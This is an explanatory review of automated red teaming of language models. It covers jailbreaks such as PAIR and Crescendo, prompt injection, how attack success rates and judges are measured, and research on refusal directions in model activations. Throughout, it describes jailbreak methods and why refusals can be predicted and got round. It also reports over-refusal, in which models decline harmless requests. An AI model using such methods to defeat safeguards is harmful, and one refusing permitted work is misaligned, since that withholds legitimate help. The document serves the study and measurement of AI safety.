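# Language models that talk other language models out of refusing: the evidence from automated red teaming

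## Refusals, jailbreaks and red teaming

A large language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers first train it on a vast body of writing, much of it from the internet. It learns grammar and chemistry from this text, but also how to write insults, scams and instructions for crimes. Before release, developers give the model safety training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests. A reply that declines such a request is called a refusal. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do something its safety training should have made it refuse.

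People have found many jailbreaks by hand, but a second language model can also find them by writing a request, reading the refusal, rewording the request and sending it again automatically. When the aim is to find a system's weaknesses on behalf of its owner or the public, researchers call this automated red teaming, and companies now use it when preparing releases. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a model released that September, reports new rounds of this testing with the company's latest in-house attacking models.

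### How a model learns to refuse

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or rate a model's replies, and training then pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic did this with an early assistant. At each turn of a conversation, a person saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. The researchers used these choices to train a separate preference model to score replies for harmlessness, then trained the assistant to produce replies that score well. They also trained the preference model to score helpfulness, because a model can be harmless by never helping anybody.

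Models that reason in text before answering can also learn from a written policy. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's two training stages. In the first, a model receives a request with the safety rules for that kind of request, and reasons through the rules before answering. A second model discards unsafe answers. The developers then train the model on the remaining examples with the rules removed, so that it learns to apply them without being shown them. In the second stage, the model answers more requests and receives a reward for each answer. For OpenAI's earlier models o1 and o3, that reward depended on whether the model had correctly refused.

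Training of this sort teaches the model to answer some requests and decline others, and the model has to judge each request largely by its wording. Small changes in wording can therefore change the response. Yuan and colleagues gave o3 two prompts that asked for exactly the same technical information. It answered the neutrally worded one in full and refused the other, which sounded only slightly more suspicious. An attacker may be able to exploit this by rewording a request.

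OpenAI's response, starting with GPT-5, was to reward the answer and stop asking only whether the model had refused. Two scores between 0 and 1 go into the reward: *s*, for how well the answer keeps to the safety policy, and *h*, for how much it helps the user. The reward is their product,

*r* = *h* × *s*,

so a very helpful answer that seriously breaks the policy earns nothing, and a curt refusal earns little. A refusal that explains itself and offers a safe alternative does better than either. To test the change, Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. The model with the new training was safer on ambiguous requests and about equally safe on openly malicious ones. These prompts came from ordinary traffic, though, and the comparison tells us little about an opponent who comes back ten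 times with a new wording.

Other developers and academics are moving the same way. *ALTSTEER* (2026), which presents a method for making refusals more constructive while a model is running, cites a growing body of work that treats bare refusal as shallow and tries to add explanations and safer alternatives. As a result, a reply may now fall between refusing and complying, which makes it harder for an attacker to tell whether it is making progress and for researchers to score the attempt.

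### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a standard vocabulary for attacks on AI, *Adversarial Machine Learning*. In it, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) define a jailbreak as "a direct prompting attack intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". "Direct" means that the attacker is the user writing the prompts.

Companies do not always accept such a broad definition of a jailbreak. In June 2026 a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator announced that he had broken Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company replied that he had merely coaxed the model into continuing despite its refusals, a longstanding weakness of nearly all language models. Anthropic said a true jailbreak would have to get past its core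 safeguards and give real help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Those safeguards are classifiers, separate programs that check for dangerous content and keep working even if the model agrees to a request. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the model's refusals and the classifiers are separate defenses. Talking a model out of refusing defeats the first, which is enough for a jailbreak in the ordinary sense. The resulting text may still not reach the user or be of any use to a criminal.

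In a prompt injection, by contrast, the attacker hides an instruction in material that the model reads on someone else's behalf, such as a web page or an email, and the model mistakes it for an instruction it should follow. The user is usually the victim. The requested act may be harmless in itself, such as forwarding a document, so training a model to refuse harmful requests does not necessarily help. Terminology varies. Vassilev and colleagues call this *indirect* prompt injection and use *direct* prompt injection for cases where users add their own instructions to those of an application's designer.

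Statistics on the two problems are easy to confuse. OpenAI treats them separately and reports that GPT-6 Astra resists both better than its predecessor did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, finds that attacks on safeguards succeed less often than they used to but still at a relatively high rate. However, its chart of the trend covers prompt injections, so it doesn't show jailbreak rates. The chart plots results reported by developers for models released between May 2024 and August 2025, with ten attempts allowed against each model.

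### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access can inspect a model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and follow its internal calculations. Black-box access means only sending text and reading replies. Some access falls between the two. Vassilev and colleagues point out that some programming interfaces let a customer adjust how randomly the model chooses its words, or return the probabilities behind its choices, and each of these reveals a little more than a chat window does. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give full white-box access, so an attacker can train the refusals out without having to argue with the model.

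Researchers' access to a model has shaped the kinds of jailbreak they build. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) divides jailbreaks into two classes. One class, token-level jailbreaks, comes from a numerical search over tokens, the word fragments that a model takes as input. The software alters the string, measures whether the change made a compliant reply more likely, and repeats. The search can take hundreds of thousands of queries, and the result is often gibberish to a human reader. Most such methods need white-box access because they use the model's internal calculations to choose which alterations to try.

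Prompt-level jailbreaks are written in ordinary language. They contain a pretext, a role for the model to play or an appeal to authority, and a person can read one and see what it is meant to do. Writing them doesn't require access to the model's internals, but it used to require human ingenuity and a lot of time.

Attacks of the first class sometimes work on closed models too. An attacker can run the search on an open-weight model and then send the resulting string to a closed one, which researchers call transfer. This search doesn't use the closed model's responses, whereas an attacker that converses with its target can use every reply it gets.

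### Why developers attack their own models

Vassilev and colleagues define red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often by adversarial methods. The most practical reason for developers to do it is that they need examples of an attack before they can train a model to withstand it, a technique known as adversarial training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the result as a game of cat and mouse, in which developers patch the flaws they know about and attackers look for new ones. One crowd-sourced project collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

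*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists four purposes for inviting outside testers. They may discover a risk that nobody had thought of, as when they found that GPT-4o's voice mode would sometimes imitate the user's voice. They may find ways round an existing safeguard, as happened in 2022 with the image generator DALL-E 2, which led OpenAI to strengthen its filters before release. Specialists bring knowledge of medicine, law or regional politics that the company lacks. Finally, an independent assessment is easier to trust than the company's assessment of itself.

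The same paper distinguishes manual from automated red teaming and describes mixtures in which people write the first attacks and a model generates more from them. The results also depend on when the testing happens. Testing a model before its safeguards are in place indicates the worst it could do, but reveals little about the product customers will use. Tests of the finished product give the most accurate picture, but by then the public already has access to it.

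Some outside groups test models uninvited and publish the results. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, tested leading models with widely accessible jailbreaks in two areas: cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Some models withstood the kinds of jailbreak it tried, while others had numerous weaknesses, and results differed widely between companies and between the two areas. Several leading models fell short of what FAR.AI regards as a minimal standard. Because of these differences, a result for one company's model may be a very poor guide to how easily another's can be jailbroken.

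### Attacker, target and judge

Automated red teaming involves three parties. The attacker is the language model that writes the messages. The target is the model that receives them. The judge decides whether the target's reply counts as a failure, and may be a third model, a simpler program or a person. Chao and colleagues state the attacker's task compactly: find a prompt *P* such that

JUDGE(*P*, *R*) = 1, where *R* ~ *q*<sub>T</sub>(*P*).

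*R* is the target's reply, and *q*<sub>T</sub>(*P*) is the range of replies the target might give to *P*, with their probabilities. The judge returns 1 for a jailbreak and 0 otherwise. The symbol ~ means that the reply is drawn at random from that range, so the same prompt may fail once and succeed the next time. The formula doesn't include the target's weights, so all three parties can be models that the experimenter reaches over the internet.

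Every published success rate depends on the judge, and stricter judging can lower the count of jailbreaks without any model having become safer. For *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), researchers at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence ran four families of automated attack over 7,826 harmful requests and had three judge models decide each apparent success by majority vote. A newer version, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), added Fable 5.1 as a target and required four out of five judges to agree.

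Their first version also reports that both targets resisted most attacks, and that disguising the text of a request by a fixed recipe had almost stopped working. Most successes came from adaptive attacks, in which the attacker tries something, looks at the response and adjusts.

### Early history, 2022 and 2023

The first red teamers of chatbots were people, some of them users acting without the developer's invitation. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after users provoked it into sending racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. Researchers later began to pay people to attack chatbots. In the largest early effort, Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attempts to get an assistant to say something harmful and rated their own success from 0 to 4. About 50 workers made some 80% of the attempts, so the collection reflects the habits of a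 fairly small group.

The workers attacked four kinds of model, each in three sizes. Among models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, larger ones were harder to attack, but the other kinds showed no such trend. At every size, the hardest to attack were systems that wrote sixteen replies and showed only the least harmful, though they tended to resist attacks by being evasive.

A few months earlier, Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) had argued in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* that human testers cost too much to cover the ways a chatbot can go wrong. They had one language model write questions, put each question to a chatbot built on the company's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, and used a classifier to pick out offensive replies. Half a million questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, or 3.7%. The team then trained the question-writing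 model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when a reply was offensive, and the rate rose above 40%. But the questions became less varied, and 78% of them contained the same word.

Perez and colleagues insisted on natural language rather than strings of nonsense because they wanted to find failures that real users might run into. They also designed the method to work without white-box access. The later attacks share both features. But the chatbot Perez and colleagues tested had only a written prompt asking it to behave, so there was no trained refusal to overcome. The questioner also didn't read an answer and revise its question, since its training passed on only a score. In DeepMind's announcement, Perez and colleagues called the method one component among the many that finding and fixing harms would need.

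Automated attackers moved from asking questions to arguing with refusals in October 2023, when Chao and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania introduced PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement). In PAIR, the attacker model sees each failed attempt with the target's reply and writes a new one. The researchers named social engineering, the practice of tricking people into handing things over, as their inspiration. The targets included GPT-4 and Claude 2, which newer models have long since replaced, so the success rates are dated, but the method has lasted better. This kind of attacker can't see the target's weights or safety policy, or look up why the target refused, which raises the question of how much it can learn from the replies alone and how much it can do with what it learns.

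## What counts as a successful attack

Researchers usually score an attacking model by its attack success rate. As Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, this is normally the share of harmful requests on which the attacker succeeds, rather than the share of its attempts that work. The attacker can try each request on a list up to a fixed number of times, and the request counts as a success if at least one try works. An attacker that first succeeds on the ninetieth try therefore scores the same on that request as one that succeeds immediately.

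The definition that Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) give in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* amounts to

ASR = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> max<sub>*t* ≤ *K*</sub> *J*(*q*<sub>*i*</sub>, *y*<sub>*i,t*</sub>).

Here *n* is the number of requests, *q*<sub>*i*</sub> is one of them, and *y*<sub>*i,t*</sub> is the target's reply on attempt *t*. *J* is the judge's verdict, 1 or 0 as before, so the maximum over *K* attempts is 1 if any attempt worked. The test's designer chooses *K*, *J* and the list of requests, and each choice can change the rate a lot even if the target stays the same.

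### How many attempts

Suppose that each attempt at a request succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. All *K* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>, so

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>.

If *p*, the chance that a single attempt works, is 5%, then 25 attempts produce at least one success about 72% of the time, and 90 attempts about 99% of the time. Ninety is a realistic number because Chao and colleagues let PAIR hold 30 separate conversations about each request, with up to three messages in each. The success rate rises here only because the attacker makes more attempts, not because the attacker improves or the target weakens.

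Scoring an attack on the best of many tries can produce lopsided comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison in which an attack called Generation Exploitation scored 89% and its rival 31%. Generation Exploitation had generated 392 replies to each request, under many different settings, and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while its rival had generated only one. A request with a 1% chance of working on any one try would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the gap is weak evidence about which attack is better.

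Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 plain requests, with no attack, to Llama 2, a small open-weight model from 2023. They repeated each request 50 times with the randomness of the model's word choice turned up. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one reply as a success. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge, and most of the others had scored below 60%. Nguyen and colleagues left the randomness at an ordinary default and used 50 other requests. Llama 2 complied with none of them when asked once, but after 100 repetitions of each, their strictest judge found a success for half. Newer models may well resist plain repetition better, but an attacker model that reads refusals and argues with them still has to succeed more often than the same number of plain repetitions before its success can be credited to the arguing.

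Real attempts are not independent draws with the same odds. An attacker that reads each refusal changes its next message, so *p* may rise as it learns, or stay near zero while it keeps trying an approach that doesn't work. Requests also differ in difficulty. Suppose half the requests on a list succeed 10% of the time and the other half never do. The average is 5%, so the simple formula gives a success rate of 72% after 25 attempts at each request, but the actual rate is 46%. After 90 attempts it is 50%, and it stays there. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) explains that the simple formula holds for the average if each attempt goes to a freshly drawn request, but fails if all the attempts go to the same one.

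Studies disagree about how the success rate rises with the number of attempts. According to *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), the gap between the success rate and 100% shrinks exponentially for any single request, by a fixed proportion with each further attempt. Averaged over many requests, the gap often shrinks much more slowly, by a fixed proportion with each doubling of the attempts (a power law), because a few requests have a very low chance of success on each attempt. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that jailbreak data follow a clean power law, and attributes one apparent departure at large numbers of attempts to the limited size of the datasets. The success rate at ten attempts therefore doesn't reliably predict the rate at a thousand, so a curve of success against attempts is more useful than a single rate.

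### Who decides

Automated attacks produce many thousands of replies, too many for people to read, so a program or another model nearly always judges whether an attack succeeded. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 replies, about half of them jailbreaks. GPT-4 did best, agreeing with the experts 88% of the time. It wrongly flagged 16% of the harmless replies and missed 7% of the jailbreaks. But for PAIR's main experiments they chose Llama Guard, a safety classifier that wrongly flagged only 7% of the harmless replies but missed 47% of the jailbreaks. They thought it better to undercount jailbreaks than to count harmless replies as jailbreaks, and others could download Llama Guard to repeat the work.

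Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for what such errors do to a reported rate. With one attempt at each request, the expected result is

expected ASR = *s* × *α* + *f* × (1 − *α*),

where *α* is the true rate, *s* is the share of real jailbreaks that the judge catches and *f* is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. Take the error rates from PAIR's test. If half of the replies really are jailbreaks, the reported rate is about 55% with GPT-4 as the judge and 30% with Llama Guard. If only 2% are, it is about 18% with GPT-4 and 8% with Llama Guard, and nearly all of that is error. The better a target resists, the more its measured failures consist of the judge's mistakes.

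Repeated attempts make a false success more likely, because each reply is another chance for the judge to flag something harmless. A judge that wrongly flagged 7% of harmless replies, independently each time, would flag at least one in a run of 25 about 84% of the time. The real figure should be lower, because many harmless replies are flat refusals that few judges would misread. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) examines an attack that makes small random changes to a request and draws up to 10,000 replies. In one comparison, this attack had the highest success rate of those tested, but the lowest after correcting for false alarms. The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies to a request before counting it as a success.

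The same team had people label 6,642 replies from attacks on four open-weight models. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless replies, four well-known automatic judges did on average only slightly better than chance. But people labelled only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged, which removed most of the easy cases. The result therefore shows how judges handle doubtful replies, while an ordinary test also includes plenty of easy ones. Still, an attack's success rate depends heavily on how the doubtful replies are judged.

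Different kinds of judges make different errors. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested judges on 596 replies that people had already labelled. A classifier built for the job caught 97% of the harmful replies, but about one in six of the replies it flagged was harmless. Of three general-purpose models, two raised fewer false alarms than the classifier, but all three missed more harmful replies, catching only between 6% and 65%. Adding a single sentence of refusal before a harmful answer also reversed between 39% and 88% of these models' correct verdicts. All three were small open-weight models, and Gao did not test the leading closed ones.

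Gao suggests multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that really are harmful. This corrects for false alarms but not for missed jailbreaks. Precision also depends on how common jailbreaks are among the replies, so a figure measured on an easy target can't be assumed to hold for a hard one. With GPT-4's error rates from PAIR's test, precision is about 85% when half the replies are jailbreaks and only about 11% when 2% are.

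Using several judges doesn't guarantee a reliable score, because the judges often disagree. In the pilot study *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley, Dong and colleagues ran 15 attacking conversations against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, and had the same three models score every reply from 1, a hard refusal, to 5, full compliance. Depending on the pair, two judges gave the same score to between 41% and 60% of the replies. Most of the disagreement was over whether a refusal was hard or soft, which doesn't affect a count of jailbreaks, and all three judges agreed on each of the four jailbreaks. The low agreement is therefore mainly a problem for measuring how close an attacker came. Four jailbreaks are too few to show that judges generally agree on the clear ones.

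Judges that agree with one another can still be wrong. Schwinn and colleagues found that, on some kinds of request, their judges were almost unanimous but regularly contradicted the human labels. Judges may make the same mistakes, and a majority vote doesn't correct those.

### When the budget and the judge change the winner

The clearest demonstration of how much these choices matter comes from Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*. They took five published attacks that work through a conversation, each introduced with its own query budget and its own judge, and ran them on the same 159 harmful requests. They first kept each attack's original design, with up to 50 exchanges with the target. Then they cut every attack to ten exchanges, with limited retries and no starting again. Separately, they replaced each attack's own judge with a rule that three judges all had to agree.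 These are the success rates against GPT-5, in per cent:

| Attack | Up to 50 exchanges, own judge | Up to 10 exchanges, own judge | Up to 50 exchanges, three judges | Up to 10 exchanges, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1 | 45.9 | 20.8 | 11.3 |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1 | 65.4 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| X-Teaming | 56.6 | 31.8 | 37.7 | 25.2 |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2 | 15.1 | 25.8 | 10.7 |
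| Crescendo | 24.1 | 24.8 | 19.0 | 18.3 |

Crescendo, which steers a conversation gradually towards the harmful request, was the weakest of the five attacks when each used its original budget and judge. When all five used the same budget and judge, it came second against one target and first against the other three. Foot-In-The-Door fell from second to last, almost entirely because it lost its lenient judge; its larger budget had made little difference. Chain of Attack had depended on both a larger budget and a lenient judge. Once budgets and judges were equal, most of the remaining variation came from how the attacks' prompts were written.

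The last column is a fairer comparison than the first, but it isn't the true success rate. Requiring three judges to agree can only lower a score, and it will exclude some real jailbreaks as well as false ones. The limit of ten exchanges is also arbitrary, and a patient attacker may use fifty. Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing only their budgets. Against Vicuna, another small open-weight model, an attack that rewrites the request beat one built on nested fiction by 64% to 32%. When they cut the rewriting attack from five lines of revisions to one and gave the fictional attack five replies instead of one, the rewriting attack lost by 16% to 66%.

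### Forbidden answers and useful ones

A success rate also depends on whether the requests are harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the 160 requests they had used, which an earlier comparison of jailbreaks had presented as violations of AI companies' policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how adult websites charge their subscribers. For requests about political activities, the earlier comparison had reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and treated them as a failure of OpenAI's safeguards. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one of the ten requests in this category would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed, so many of the answers counted as successful attacks may not have broken it.

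Even when a request is clearly harmful, researchers disagree about what a reply must contain for the attack to count as successful. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) lists the tests used in well-known jailbreak studies. Some check only that the reply contains no stock refusal phrase. Others check whether it responds to the question, is harmful, or breaks OpenAI's or Meta's usage policy. A reply can easily pass one test and fail another.

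Nguyen and colleagues report an extreme case, an attack that translated requests into languages that appear rarely in training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and translated the replies back. It succeeded 96.0% of the time by the no-refusal test, the best of eight attacks. When a model judged how specific and convincing the answers were, it succeeded 2.7% of the time, the worst of the eight. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing or saying anything harmful.

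Other replies look like answers but are made up. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"*, concluded that many apparent jailbreaks were hallucinations. A judge without expert knowledge may be unable to tell the difference. Schwinn and colleagues told their labellers to count a reply as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if the instructions would fail in practice. That rule is sensible for studying whether safety training holds but poor for estimating how much help a criminal would get.

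JailMeter sets a stricter test. It breaks a reply into pieces, keeps those that bear on the original request, and counts a success only if they form a complete answer. Huang and colleagues tested it on 330 replies from GPT-4o mini, after removing obvious refusals, and it matched human labels 97.27% of the time. The labellers used the same definition, so this shows that JailMeter applies the definition well, but not that the definition is right. A partial answer counts as a failure, though it may be all that someone with some expertise needs, and Owiredu-Ashley and colleagues regard such in-between replies as among the most important for safety. A complete answer can also count as a success even if it is wrong.

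To measure correctness, researchers need questions with known answers, and few people want to publish an answer key for making weapons. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got round this by making models refuse harmless questions. They trained or instructed versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 to decline biology and mathematics, jailbroke them, and marked the answers. In another version they reworded school arithmetic so that it was about counting bombs. Their measure is

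jailbreak tax = (*B* − *A*) / *B*,

where *B* is the share of questions that the original model answers correctly and *A* is the share of correct answers among the replies in which the jailbroken model did answer. A model that falls from 90% correct to 45% pays a tax of 50%. Some attacks cost almost nothing. But PAIR and a related method called TAP caused some of the largest losses, with accuracy in mathematics falling by up to 92%. For attacks of this kind, then, getting past a refusal may be much easier than getting a good answer. Rewriting a request until the target accepts it can change or bury the original question.

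More recent evidence suggests that a defender shouldn't count on jailbreaks to make a model's answers much worse. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on several of Anthropic's models, using five sets of science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score. Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning at maximum effort, lost 7.7%. Stronger models seem better able to follow a convoluted prompt and still answer the question inside it. The comparison with PAIR is imperfect, because all 28 jailbreaks inserted the question into a fixed template, sometimes in code, and no attacking model rewrote it. Rewriting the question might reduce the score more, even with a strong target.

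Both studies tested whether the answers were correct, which is closer to measuring harm than checking that the model didn't refuse. But neither tested whether the answers let a person do anything they couldn't have done with a search engine.

### Questions to ask of a success rate

One real jailbreak is enough to prove that a weakness exists. Using a rate to rank attacks or models takes more evidence, and a reader should ask the following:

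- How many attempts did the attacker get at each request, and could it abandon a conversation and start again?
- How often did the plain request succeed when the researchers repeated it the same number of times?
- Did a successful reply have to be useful, or was it enough that the target didn't refuse?
- How often did the judge agree with people on replies from this particular target and this particular attack? An average over other models can hide a large difference. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two equally vulnerable models score 46% and 60%, although the judge is 80% accurate on both.
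- Did the judge that scored the results also guide the attack? If so, the attacker may have learned to please the judge.
- Would answering the requests actually do harm, and can outsiders read them?
- Was the target a bare model, or a product with classifiers and other filters around it?
- How many requests were there, and did anyone repeat the experiment? The ADVERSA pilot's four jailbreaks in 15 conversations make a rate of 27%, but with so few conversations a 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 55%.

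## Why refusals can be predicted from outside

An attacker may be able to guess what a target model will refuse, because refusals follow patterns that depend on both the request and its wording. Rewording a request can help because it changes the probability that the model refuses. An attacker that can guess which wordings have a low probability of refusal can start with those.

Being able to predict a model's refusals helps an attacker only where those refusals don't match the actual harm in a request. A model that refused every harmful request, however it was worded, would be perfectly predictable, but knowing its pattern wouldn't help anyone get around it.

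### Two explanations from 2023

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), the best-known account of these departures, tests 30 ways of presenting a request on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, and proposes two reasons why safety training fails.

The researchers called the first cause "competing objectives". Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. One attack added instructions about how the model should phrase its reply, and GPT-4 gave harmful answers to a quarter of the requests. When the researchers reversed the instructions, it gave none, so the effect came from what the instructions said, not from merely adding text.

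The second reason, mismatched generalisation, is that safety training covers fewer kinds of text than general training. A model learns many languages, formats and codes from the internet, but its developers can show it harmful requests in only some of them. GPT-3.5 mostly couldn't follow requests written in a common computer encoding. GPT-4 was capable enough to follow them, and it answered about a third of the harmful ones.

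Claude v1.3's refusals followed a pattern visible from outside. Anthropic had apparently trained it to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack in the study failed on it. But it also refused a harmless question presented as role play, so the training seems to have taught it to refuse requests for their form as much as their content. Other kinds of attack still worked. For each of 32 harmful requests drawn from the companies' own red teaming, at least one of 28 attacks succeeded.

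Wei and colleagues argued that making models bigger would solve neither problem, because the conflict between aims lies in what developers train for, and each new ability is one more thing for safety training to cover. They acknowledged that they had only indirect evidence, because they couldn't inspect the closed models or their training data.

### What later work confirmed and corrected

Later experiments support the second explanation more directly. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) examines harmful passages that are left unfinished for the model to complete. After researchers trained a model to refuse some kinds of unfinished passage, most of the other kinds they tested became more likely to succeed as jailbreaks. The paper concludes that the model had learned surface patterns rather than the underlying idea of a harmful continuation. *Generalization Limits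 of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) also reports supporting experiments, which combined attacks to move a request further from anything in the safety training.

The two explanations are hard to separate. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), which studies requests recast in literary styles, attributes one style mainly to each explanation but says that both probably operate at once. If almost any successful jailbreak can be attributed to either, the theory is hard to refute. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the pair a prominent hypothesis and says that the reasons for particular failures remain poorly understood. Studying the models' internals is one way to learn more.

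### Refusal as an internal state

As a model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues averaged the activations for a set of harmful instructions and subtracted the average for a set of harmless ones. The difference is a direction in the space of possible activations. In 13 open-weight chat models, removing this direction largely stopped refusals, and adding it made the models refuse harmless instructions. For example, one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

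Researchers have since revised the idea that a single direction controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, summarises work by Wollschläger and colleagues that found families of directions that can control it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 sets of prompts, including requests for help with crime, questions too incomplete to answer and tasks beyond a model's abilities. Each set had its own direction, and most pairs of directions were only moderately similar. Yet strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for missing details.

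In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models have one internal signal for whether a request is harmful and another for whether they will refuse it. To tell the signals apart, they gave models harmless instructions, each followed by a question about whether the instruction could cause harm. Strengthening the harm signal changed the model's answer from no to yes. Strengthening the refusal signal generally left the answer at no, although it made the model refuse when given the instruction alone. A model can therefore refuse a request that it internally classes as harmless, or comply with one that it classes as harmful. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks get models to comply with harmful requests by lowering the refusal signal while the harm signal stays high.

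In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the refusal and harm signals during three kinds of successful attack on small Llama and Qwen models. Asking the model to adopt a persona lowered the refusal signal but left the harm signal high. PAIR's rewordings lowered the harm signal, and disguising the request as computer code lowered both. These results loosely fit the two explanations from 2023. Under the persona attack, the model still registers the request as harmful but gives another aim priority, while PAIR and the code disguise present harm in a form that the model doesn't register. But PAIR's prompts raised the refusal signal and still got answers, so that signal evidently doesn't determine the outcome alone. For the persona attack and PAIR, the harm signal also came back strongly while the model was writing its answer, too late to stop it.

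In *Refusal Before Decoding*, Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of three open-weight models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The classifiers could distinguish prompts that call for refusal from ordinary ones well before the model's final layer. As Collu and colleagues point out, finding information in the activations doesn't prove that the model uses it. The labels also recorded the kind of prompt, not whether the model refused it, so the classifiers may have detected that a prompt was harmful rather than that the model would refuse.

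A model's internal refusal direction can also differ between languages. Earlier research had reported roughly parallel directions across languages, but *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that while the direction for Belarusian was close to the one for English, those for Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba diverged substantially. Knowledge of a model's refusals in English may therefore be of little help to an attacker trying to predict its refusals in Yoruba.

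A black-box attacker can't see any of these signals. The research suggests that refusals depend on something regular enough for a simple calculation to detect, but an outsider still has to work out which wordings affect it.

### What refusals of harmless requests reveal

Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, offers evidence that outsiders can collect without asking for anything harmful. If a model refuses a harmless request that resembles a harmful one, the resemblance must be part of the reason. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026), a paper on AI agents, summarises two standard tests. XSTest attributes over-refusal to "lexical overfitting", or greater sensitivity to certain words than to meaning. OR-Bench found that models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often.

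Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, traced refusals of harmless requests to the examples used in safety training. They took harmful requests from that training and removed only the harmful part. One request asked how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents; the cleaned version asked how to get documents out of the cabinet legally. Before safety training, a version of Llama 3 refused 4% of the cleaned requests. After training on a mixture of refusals and ordinary answers, it refused 71%. The researchers then reworded the cleaned requests in three steps, each further from the original, and by the last step the refusal rate had fallen to 45%. So the model had learned to associate refusal with harmless parts of the training examples, and the association weakened as requests became less like those examples.

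The training in this experiment was much cruder than a commercial developer's. In one test, it left the model refusing 96% of school arithmetic problems. Xue and colleagues reduced that to 1% by replacing about 22,000 general harmless examples with 248 that resembled the harmful ones. The model then failed to refuse between 2% and 8% of harmful requests, depending on the test, up from at most 1.4%. Choosing training examples carefully can therefore weaken a refusal pattern without removing it.

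*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) offers an explanation for the spread. When training changes a model's response to one prompt, it also changes its responses to prompts it processes similarly. The paper tracked this influence during safety training and found it particularly strong between harmful prompts and harmless ones that look harmful. The process that teaches a model to refuse new harmful requests therefore also teaches it to refuse these harmless ones.

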